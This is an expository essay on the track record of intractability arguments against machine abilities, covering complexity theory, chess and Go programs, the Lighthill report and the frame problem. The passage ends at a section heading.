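# The track record of intractability arguments against machine capabilities

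## What an intractability argument claims, and how to score one

An intractability argument is an argument that a machine cannot have some ability because it would need more computation, data or precision than any machine will ever have. A critic can make one without believing that brains are special or that machines cannot really think. Scientists and philosophers have made such arguments about chess, common sense, weather forecasting and protein folding. In a recent example, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, is mathematically impossible because nobody can build adequate models of systems as complex as human beings.

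Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sorted dozens of impossibility theorems by mechanism. One class was intractability, which covers things that are possible in principle but that limits on memory or computing power rule out in practice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, showed why a sceptic about machine behaviour ends up making this kind of claim. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and must say whether it is a person or a program. If no judge ever needs more than 10^20 bits of conversation, which is a generous limit, then a finite table could list every possible conversation so far with a suitable next reply beside each. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but it would pass the test, so a program that passes exists in the mathematical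 sense. Aaronson argued that someone who still opposes the possibility of AI in principle can either say that passing is not enough for having a mind, which is a different debate, or conjecture that running or finding such a program takes an astronomical amount of resources. He added that nobody could expect to prove such a conjecture in the foreseeable future.

### The three premises

An invented case shows the usual structure. A hospital has 100 night shifts to fill and two nurses who can fill them, one per night. A critic says that no machine will ever draw up a good rota:

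1. To draw up a good rota, a machine must find the best of all possible rotas.
2. Finding the best one means trying them all, and there are 2^100.
3. No machine will ever try that many.
4. Therefore no machine will ever draw up a good rota.

Line 1 is the requirement premise, that having the ability requires solving one particular problem. Line 2 is the cost premise, that solving that problem takes at least a stated amount of time, data or precision. Line 3 is the budget premise, that no machine will ever have that amount. The conclusion follows from these premises, and the critic's arithmetic is right. 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30, so a machine that tried 10^18 rotas a second would need about 40,000 years.

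The requirement premise is too strong, because the hospital would be content with any rota that leaves no gaps and that both nurses accept. The cost premise may be false as well. Suppose the only rule is that nobody works three nights running, and each nurse has scored each night by how much she would like to work it. A program can then go through the calendar in order, keeping only the best-scoring rota so far for each of the four possible assignments of the last two nights. It considers at most eight extensions a night, about 800 in all, and finds the best possible rota without examining most of the 2^100 rotas.

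The budget premise is the most secure premise in this example. Each extra night doubles the number of possible rotas, so a machine a thousand times faster could try all the rotas for only about ten more nights in the same time.

Published arguments seldom follow these steps exactly, but the one in Dean and Naibo's *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) follows them closely. They argue that finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics and is as difficult as a certain formal problem (requirement), that this problem has very high complexity (cost), and that no hardware people can build and use will decide arbitrary instances of such a problem (budget). They present this as an update of arguments that James Lighthill made in 1973 and Michael Rabin made in 1974.

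### Computation: growth, hardness and proof

Lighthill also gave the field the phrase "combinatorial explosion", which means that the number of possibilities multiplies by a constant factor with each added step or part. Adding one night to the rota, for example, doubles the number. Computer scientists contrast this exponential growth with polynomial growth, in which the amount of computation rises as a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

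| Size n | n² | n³ | 2^n | Time for 2^n steps at 10^18 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 5 × 10^34 years |

By convention, a polynomial method counts as efficient and an exponential one as inefficient. Aaronson concedes that this is only a rule of thumb: a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential but needs fewer than three steps at n = 100 million, while a method that takes n^10000 steps is polynomial but useless. Growth rates describe what happens as n increases without limit. Strictly, they imply nothing about any particular size, so a premise about how much computation a task requires needs a number for a specific size.

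Many intractability arguments take their premise about how much computation a problem requires from the theory of NP-completeness. Some problems, such as Sudoku, have solutions that are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true when it is built from clauses of three terms, such as "Ann works Monday, or Ben works Tuesday, or Ann is off on Friday". NP-hard problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, and their solutions may not be easy to check. Nobody knows a fast method that always works for either kind, and a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

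NP-completeness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, rather than the inputs that occur in practice. It is therefore a mistake to call a particular formula hard because 3-SAT is NP-complete. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives a simple counterexample: if the clauses have only two terms each, a fast method exists. Similarly, deciding whether a certain tiny neural network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, but *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this does not make every practical case of training hard.

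In practice, people tackle NP-hard problems with heuristics, which usually work well but carry no guarantee, or they accept an answer close to the best. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard, and trying every order is infeasible beyond a few dozen cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. The essay also lists other ways around a hardness result, such as using random choices, exploiting special features of the inputs, or changing the task. For example, engineers who can't make a warehouse robot see well can paint lines on the floor. Most of these methods leave the theorem intact but remove the need to solve the problem it covers, so they count against the requirement premise.

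A problem is undecidable if no program, however slow, answers it correctly for every input. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop running. An argument that rests on undecidability has the most extreme premise possible about the computation required, since no finite amount is enough. But undecidability, too, is a statement about all inputs together. It is easy to see that many particular programs stop, and anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it.

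A premise about how much computation a task requires is more secure if someone has proved it. Sorting 100 names by comparing them two at a time takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 100! possible orders and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. This lower bound is proved, so no future discovery will overturn it, but it applies only to methods that sort by comparison. A program that sorts whole numbers digit by digit is not subject to it, because it never compares two numbers.

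Strong lower bounds are rarely proved outright. The field lacks the tools to do so and relies on assumptions, as Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). Researchers instead prove conditional lower bounds, which show that a problem is hard if some unproved conjecture is true. The best-known conjecture is that P ≠ NP, meaning that no fast method exists for the NP-complete problems. Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, gives two reasons for believing it in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast method and failed, though he does not regard this as mathematical evidence. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would also solve all the others quickly, which he finds more persuasive, though still not a proof. Other conjectures have been supported only by failed searches for a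 fast method. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, which AI systems refuted in October 2026. When a conjecture is refuted, the bounds that assumed it lose their support but may still be true, as Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog.

### Data: how many examples a learner needs

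A different family of arguments puts the shortage in data. The sample complexity of a learning task is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Leslie Valiant's theory of 1984, which Aaronson explains for philosophers, supplies a formula. Let the learner choose among a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is correct, and let it pick any that fits all the examples it has seen. To be sure, with a probability of failure no greater than δ, that the chosen hypothesis errs on at most a fraction ε of future cases, it is enough to have

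m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. The reasoning is short. A hypothesis that errs more often than ε survives m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H|(1 − ε)^m. Setting this no higher than δ and solving for m gives the formula.

Because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, a huge number of hypotheses doesn't always require a huge amount of data. With 2^100 hypotheses, about 7,400 examples are enough for an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of 1%. But if the learner can assume nothing, so that any yes-or-no labelling of the 100-bit strings might be right, there are 2^(2^100) hypotheses, and the learner can only guess the label of a string it hasn't seen. Any learner would then need at least about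 10^30 examples. An argument from lack of data therefore depends on its requirement premise, that is, on whether the ability requires learning an arbitrary pattern or one with structure that a learner can exploit.

The formula applies only if future cases come from the same source as the examples. It also doesn't show how to find a hypothesis that fits the examples, and that search can be intractable even when data are plentiful.

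### Precision: the forecast horizon

Arguments from chaos concern neither time nor data. Chaos is the growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state until they dominate its later state. While the error is still small it grows by a constant factor per unit of time, so that after a time t it equals the initial error multiplied by e^(λt). The rate λ, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent, belongs to the system and not to the forecaster. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest that the user can tolerate, and solving for that moment gives the forecast horizon:

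t = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Halving the initial error doubles the ratio inside the logarithm, which adds (ln 2)/λ to t. This is the time a small error takes to double, so each halving extends t by only one error-doubling time, however accurate the measurement already was.

Suppose the error in forecasting a double pendulum, one rod hinged to the end of another, doubles every half second. If someone measures its angle to within 1 degree and can tolerate an error of 32 degrees, the error can double five times, which allows a forecast of two and a half seconds. Measuring to within half a degree extends the forecast to three seconds. A forecast one minute ahead would involve 120 doublings, so the initial error could be no more than about 2 × 10^-35 degrees. At the end of a metre-long rod, that is a displacement far smaller than an atomic nucleus. The cost and budget premises both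 seem indisputable here, and faster computers don't help.

Again, the premise to examine is the requirement premise. A machine can keep the pendulum upright without knowing where the pendulum will be in a minute. It can measure the angle many times a second and correct each small error before it grows. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a similar idea from John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control."

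### Scoring a claim

Three questions are enough to score an intractability argument once time has passed. Did machines gain the ability in question? If so, which premise was wrong? Does a narrower version of the claim still hold?

Scoring a claim means checking whether a machine has the ability the critic named, at the standard the critic set, and within any period the critic specified, such as the next ten years. If no machine has the ability yet, the claim has held so far, and a claim that machines will never have it cannot be confirmed beyond that. This does not show that the argument was good, since machines may lack an ability because nobody has tried very hard to build it.

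Once a machine has the ability, at least one of the argument's premises must have been false, and it matters which. If the premise about available computation was false, the critic underestimated hardware. If the premise about how much computation the problem takes was false, somebody found a better method. If the false premise was that the ability requires solving the problem, the mathematics may be entirely correct and the problem as hard as ever, because the machine got the ability without solving it. A narrower claim is then usually still true. The rota critic was wrong about rotas, but no machine will list all 2^100 of them, and finding the best one can still be very hard if arbitrary rules replace the simple one.

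People remember intractability claims that failed better than those that held, so a tally of well-known cases will overstate how often such claims fail. For example, a machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about eleven trillion years to try every key of a 128-bit cipher. Engineers have relied on this kind of reasoning for decades, but it gets no news coverage.

The record can also be distorted by attributing intractability arguments to people who never made them. Many people who calculated huge numbers never concluded that machines would fail. Some, like Claude Shannon on chess, did the calculation to show that one method was hopeless and a better one was needed, and later writers treated the figure as a prediction of failure. A calculation that a method takes 2^100 steps becomes an intractability argument only when someone adds that the ability requires that many steps and that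 no machine will ever perform them.

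## Chess, Go and the explosion of possible moves

The first famous number in this history is Claude Shannon's estimate, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can go about 1,000 ways, and a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one game every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 3 × 10^106 years. He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but rejected it because there are roughly 10^43 positions.

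Shannon set perfect play aside as impractical and aimed for "a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player". He also rejected an older argument that equated machine play with perfect play. In the nineteenth century, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a touring chess "automaton" must have a man hidden inside, because it sometimes lost and a real machine would always win. There was a man inside, but Shannon called the reasoning a non sequitur, because a machine that always wins is much harder to build than one that wins occasionally.

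Shannon's own design looks ahead a few moves, then uses an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position, to estimate who is better off. His example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The program scores the positions where it stops and works backwards, assuming that White will choose the highest score and Black the lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

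A program that followed every line for three moves by each side would have about 10^9 positions to score. At a microsecond each, that would take more than 16 minutes a move, and the program would still play weakly because it would often stop in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Shannon called this exhaustive search a type A strategy. He preferred a type B strategy, which follows captures and checks until the position settles and ignores pointless moves. He had evidence that people play this way. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and one of them considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

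Some of Shannon's successors were too optimistic. In a 1957 talk quoted in Open Philanthropy (2016), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the best chess programs still played at an amateur level. Britain's Science Research Council asked an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, known for his work on fluid dynamics, to assess the whole field of artificial intelligence. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four responses as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

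Lighthill approved of automation for specific purposes and of computer models of the brain. He criticised the research in between, which he called "building robots" and which included programs for chess, language and common-sense problem solving. As a mathematician, the one general cause he singled out for the field's disappointments was a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He argued that this explosion makes methods that work with a small store of knowledge fail with a large one. He applied the argument to automated theorem proving and to speech, where he thought a machine could learn to recognise only a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits. He also applied it to Terry Winograd's admired program for conversing about blocks on a table-top. Extending that program to a much wider subject, Lighthill wrote, "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial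 explosion".

Lighthill used chess as his test case. The best programs played like experienced county club players in England, and masters beat them easily. He knew that these programs did not search every line, but he objected that they relied on heuristics to avoid doing so. In chess, this meant an evaluation function that people had built from their own knowledge of the game. In his view, the machine contributed speed and reliability, while people supplied the intelligence. If avoiding the explosion of possible moves always depends on human knowledge of one narrow field, a general problem solver cannot avoid it. He reported a general view among students of this work that it was unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century.

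Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the combinatorial explosion was Lighthill's only serious argument against basic research and that AI researchers had known about it for years. They developed heuristics to cut down the search. Nobody could yet know whether heuristics would be enough for very large bodies of knowledge, and he called Lighthill's doubt "almost an act of faith". Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, listed methods the field had already produced for pruning a search. The other two respondents were closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with him, though he allowed that there was at least one general theorem about heuristic search. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague at Edinburgh, praised the critique and differed mainly in wanting more work on abstract theories of thinking.

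John McCarthy gave a technical reply to Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that researchers had recognised the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He also thought Lighthill had misunderstood chess programs by assuming, as the first programmers had, that the skill lay in the evaluation function. Experiments showed that the choice of which lines to examine mattered more. McCarthy's notes for a debate with Lighthill that the BBC filmed in June 1973, preserved as SAILDART's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), also say that programs lost because they looked at the wrong variations.

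McCarthy also wrote that master-level chess would probably need programs that could recognise general patterns of pieces, and that a successful Go program would certainly need the ability to split a position into separate subproblems. He bet David Levy, an international master, £250 that a chess program would beat Levy in the ten years to 1978. McCarthy lost the bet when Levy won the deciding match.

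The Lighthill report did great damage to AI research in Britain. Bushell (2025), the Royal Society's modern records archivist, writes in the history *Brain boxes* that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, describes a decade-long loss of confidence that ended with the government's Alvey programme of 1983, after which his department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15. Accounts differ about other countries. Howe thinks the United States suffered less, but Bundy (2019), a researcher who came to Edinburgh in 1971, describes drastic cuts across the world in the talk *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

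The argument from combinatorial explosion does not explain all of this. Howe writes that the council commissioned the survey after learning of quarrels among Edinburgh's senior staff. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone with that belief would have disliked chess programs even if they had been winning.

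Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000, and his forecast held until then, since nobody had built a general learning system of the kind he described. Some of his correspondents had told him to expect machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by that year, and they were wrong. But his idea that people would always have to supply the knowledge that keeps a search small later proved wrong.

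### Pruning, and Deep Blue

Alpha-beta pruning, one of the methods on Michie's list, lets a program skip most of a search without changing the answer. In Shannon's illustration, White's first move guarantees at least +1, and the first reply examined to the second move gives −7. The program can skip Black's other replies to the second move, because Black can always choose the one that gives −7, which makes that move worse than the first. If the program happens to examine Black's strongest reply to each move first, it scores five final positions instead of nine.

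Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. With b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, a full search scores b^d final positions. For an even depth, and with the best move always examined first, alpha-beta scores only

2b^(d/2) − 1

positions. With 35 moves and 8 plies, the full search has 35^8, or about 2 × 10^12, final positions. Alpha-beta needs 2 × 35^4 − 1 = 3,001,249. At a million positions a second, that is three seconds instead of 26 days. The exponent halves because, to show that a line is bad for one player, a program needs only one good answer by the other, so on about half the plies it can look at a single move.

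A program doesn't know the best move in advance. If it tried moves in random order, it would score something like 35^6 positions, or 1.8 billion, so programs try captures first and use the results of shallower searches to guess a good order. Even with perfect pruning, the growth remains exponential. Shannon's 10^120 games would be reduced to about 10^60, which is still far too many to search. Pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation, which helps only if it doesn't need to see the end of the game.

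Shannon preferred selective search, but he did not have alpha-beta, and programmers who did eventually moved away from his approach. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better search algorithms made type A programs stronger. IBM's Deep Blue was mainly a type A program. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips and scored them with an evaluation function that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. At three minutes a move, 200 million positions a second comes to about 4 × 10^10 positions, a tiny fraction of what perfect play by Shannon's first method would take. The match also counted against McCarthy's guess that a master-level program would need to handle general patterns flexibly,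 since Deep Blue won without doing so, using a deep search and a detailed formula.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. The size of that number, often given as the reason programs played Go badly for so long, was only part of the difficulty. On a 9 × 9 board, players have about as many choices as in chess, and programs were weak there too. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. Nobody knew of a comparable formula for Go, so a program that looked eight moves ahead had no good way to judge the positions it reached.

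Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, and perhaps longer. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed in an interview with *Wired* that it would take another ten years. It happened in 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and two years after Coulom's.

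Coulom himself had supplied half of the solution in 2006, with Monte Carlo tree search. To evaluate a position, the program plays the game out to the end, quickly and more or less at random, and records who wins, rather than scoring the position by formula. It repeats this thousands of times. Each time, it follows the tree of moves it has built so far, adds a new position, plays out the game from there, and updates the average result of every move on the path. The program tries moves with good averages more often in later trials, so the tree grows deeper along promising lines than elsewhere.

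The other half was to let neural networks learn the judgement that nobody could write down. AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built, used two kinds. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. DeepMind trained it first to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved it through games against itself. A value network estimates from the position alone who will win. At each step of the search the program picks the move with the highest value of

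Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability from the policy network, n is the number of trials the move has had, N is the number for all moves together, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

Suppose that after 100 trials, with c = 1 and results between 0 and 1, move X has had 60 trials with an average of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.4. Its total is 0.55 + 4/61, or about 0.62. Move Y has had 20 trials with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.50 + 3/21, or about 0.64. The program therefore tries Y next, because Y's average is only slightly lower and the program has examined it much less. A move with no trials and a probability of 0.001 gets a total of 0.01, so the program will probably never look at it. The program ignores most of Go's 250 choices per turn for this reason.

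In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its developers reported that, in an earlier match against the European champion, it had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo needed much less search, even though Go has far more possible moves than chess, because its judgement was better.

AlphaGo first learned from human games, so Lighthill could have said that part of its intelligence came from people. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone, played against itself, and reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. People designed its learning method but gave it no knowledge of openings, patterns or the value of a queen.

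Free programs now play both chess and Go far better than any human. Stockfish, a leading chess program, combines alpha-beta search with a small neural network that scores positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold of superhuman play for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, at 64 visits a move. A visit is one step of the tree search.

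### Perfect play, and the positions programs get wrong

The requirement premise failed because a machine only had to play better than the best humans to beat them, and they can't search 10^120 games either. Faster hardware helped Deep Blue a great deal, but it still left a full search out of reach.

The claim that perfect play takes a great deal of computation has held, and for generalised versions of chess and Go it is a theorem. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess on an n × n board with correspondingly more pieces, the time needed to decide who wins under perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for Go in 1983, under a common version of its rules on repetition. These proofs don't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture, but they don't establish how hard perfect play is on the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

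Whether anyone will solve ordinary chess is a separate question. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, after a computation begun 18 years earlier. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof needed only about 10^14 of them because, as in alpha-beta search, most bad moves didn't have to be examined. Hiroki Takizawa reported in 2023 that Othello is also a draw. Nobody knows whether White can force a win in chess, which starts with 32 pieces, and complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with up to seven.

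Strong Go programs can also make terrible mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program was not good at Go, but it steered games towards positions that KataGo misjudged. Typically, KataGo's stones formed a ring around a small enemy group, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was about to be captured. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several leading programs without a computer's help.

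Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had been adding hand-written examples of the trick to its training since December 2022, and the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, in case the architecture caused the weakness. New attackers beat all three defences. The results for the first two defences, at different amounts of search, were as follows.

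| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 network | Lures KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written examples, May 2024 network | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The ninth attacker, also using a ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A newly trained attacker, also using a ring | 512 | 81% |

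The two-stone attack took 6% as much computation as training its victim, and the newly trained attacker in the last row took less than 5%. More search by the defender reduced its losses but did not end them, even at a thousand times the superhuman threshold. Unlike a human opponent, the attackers had the advantage of unlimited queries to the defender's network during training.

A narrower sceptical claim therefore survived these tests, namely that a program can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still lose to one that looks for its worst positions. This does not support the argument from combinatorial explosion, because the positions are not hard to analyse. Amateurs handle the rings correctly, and novices can learn the defence. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method is the cause. A program that practises only against copies of itself may seldom reach a position that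 both sides misjudge, so it has little chance to correct the error.

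## The frame problem and common sense

A chess program has complete information about what a move changes. One piece goes to a new square, sometimes another leaves the board, and the rest stay where they were. Lighthill's doubts were about machines that would have to act without such rules. In 1969, four years before his report, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one reason this is hard and called it the frame problem. Philosophers later used the name for a larger problem: how a machine could pick out what matters in a situation without checking all its stored information. Some concluded that no program built on explicit facts and rules could do it.

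### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes wanted programs to plan by proving theorems about the results of actions. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. They could not prove that this simple plan works, because nothing in their description implied that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They had to add that as a premise.

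A premise of this kind, called a frame axiom, states that a particular action leaves a particular fact unchanged, for example that painting a block does not move it. McCarthy and Hayes noted that n actions and m changeable facts might require mn frame axioms, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, gives a worst case of twice as many, because a true fact staying true and a false fact staying false need separate axioms.

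Neither figure is large for a modern computer. The trouble was that a person had to think of every one of these axioms, and the program then had to reason with them efficiently. McCarthy and Hayes proposed listing what each action changes and presuming that everything else stays the same. They did not conclude that machines would fail.

It took about two decades to make precise the presumption that things stay the same. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but a conclusion based on this presumption must be withdrawn when someone thinks of an exception, such as a block changing color because it was moved into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore invented logics that can withdraw conclusions. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that these could fail on a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. The logic allowed two outcomes.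 In one the victim dies, and in the other the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each outcome contains one departure from the presumption, so the logic gave no basis for preferring the sensible one.

Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 works in ordinary logic. Instead of listing what each action leaves alone, the programmer lists, for each fact, the actions that can change it. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* credits Andrew Haas with an earlier version of the idea: if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down. Reiter combined everything that can change one fact into a single successor-state axiom, which has the form

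F holds after action a ⟺ a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make F false.

Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, apply this to breakage. An object is broken after an action if and only if it is fragile and was dropped, a bomb was exploded next to it, or it was already broken and was not repaired. This implies that an intact vase stays intact when Canada elects a new prime minister, without a separate axiom about vases and elections.

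The 1,000 facts now need 1,000 successor-state axioms, and another 100 axioms state when each action is possible. The program must also treat differently named actions as different, which takes about 5,000 more statements if written out in full, but a computer can generate those. The successor-state axioms stay short as long as few actions affect each fact.

Soutchanski says this solves the frame problem "sometimes". It requires a complete list of causes, a definite result for each action, and a programmer who has worked out any indirect effects beforehand. The method also shortens only the description. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the problem of description length from the inferential problem, the work of carrying each unchanged fact forward from one step to the next, and offers a different formalism to deal with the latter. In the Stanford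 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan, who wrote a book on the subject, judges the logical problem "more-or-less solved".

### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrated the larger problem with a story about three robots. Each must rescue its spare battery from a room, but the battery is on a wagon that also holds a time bomb. The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones, but it is still listing those when the bomb explodes.

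Better axioms might have saved R1, but the other two robots had the right knowledge and ran out of time. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot has a million facts and can check a million items a second. It can check every fact individually in one second. But R1 needed to combine the fact that it was about to pull the wagon with the fact that the bomb was on the wagon. A million facts form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, which would take nearly six days to check. Checking every set of three would take more than 5,000 years.

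This can become an intractability argument. To act sensibly, a machine must find everything relevant to its action. Since anything might be relevant, it must check every combination of facts, which no machine can do before the bomb goes off.

Dennett did not draw this conclusion. He thought the frame problem was deep, unsolved and perhaps insoluble in the form people then gave it, but he called it "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI". A person can make a midnight snack without first considering whether mayonnaise dissolves knives. Unless this ability is supernatural, it works with limited resources, and Dennett credited AI researchers with noticing that nobody knew how.

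Programs of the time mostly used what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts that an action obviously changes and leaving the rest alone. In Shanahan's example, a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard updates the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but it may miss that a spoon in the cup has moved too. Like other heuristics, the strategy is fast and usually right.

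### Fodor and Dreyfus

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who otherwise defended the idea that thinking is computation, argued in 1983 that heuristics do not address the frame problem. He compared everyday belief with science, where a finding in one field can turn out to bear on any other. Botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if somebody saw the connection. Nobody can tell in advance which beliefs might matter, so the part of the mind that settles what to believe must be able to draw on all of them. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and regarded it as a fundamental barrier to explaining that part of the mind as computation.

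Fodor's puzzle was how a machine could work out what is relevant in the first place, so it is not answered by the objection that searching a huge store of information can be fast. A search engine, as Shanahan points out, finds every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone had to choose those two words.

McDermott objected that people also overlook consequences, so a machine should be allowed to. Fodor replied that this does not explain where to limit the search for consequences. His reply is fair if the aim is a theory of the mind, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines, because a machine whose limit works has the ability even if nobody can explain why.

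Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, thought rules could never supply such a limit. A rule for deciding what is relevant has to fit the context. A programmer could add rules for recognising contexts, but these would have to pick out the relevant features of each context, which requires a broader context, and so on. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they do not deal with the world mainly by consulting stored descriptions of it. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) develops the same diagnosis.

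Writers often exaggerate what Dreyfus predicted. He is said to have claimed that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess, but the philosophers Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced this story to a 1965 report in which he mentioned only that one program had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. There he also accepted that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. He did list chess among the games that are uncomputable in practice, and Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as an argument by elimination. A program could search every line of play, but that takes too long. It could use a mathematical shortcut, such as the one that wins the matchstick game nim, but chess has none. It could follow experts' rules of thumb, but experts know when to break such rules and can't put that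 knowledge into further rules.

Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus overlooked a fourth possibility, using records of what experts had done. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that had worked well in the same position, so the grandmasters did not have to explain their choices. This was only one part of Deep Blue, and AlphaZero later learned chess without any human games, but the point applies well beyond chess. Dreyfus may have been right that people cannot write their know-how down as rules, but a machine may still be able to acquire it.

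### The box in the pen

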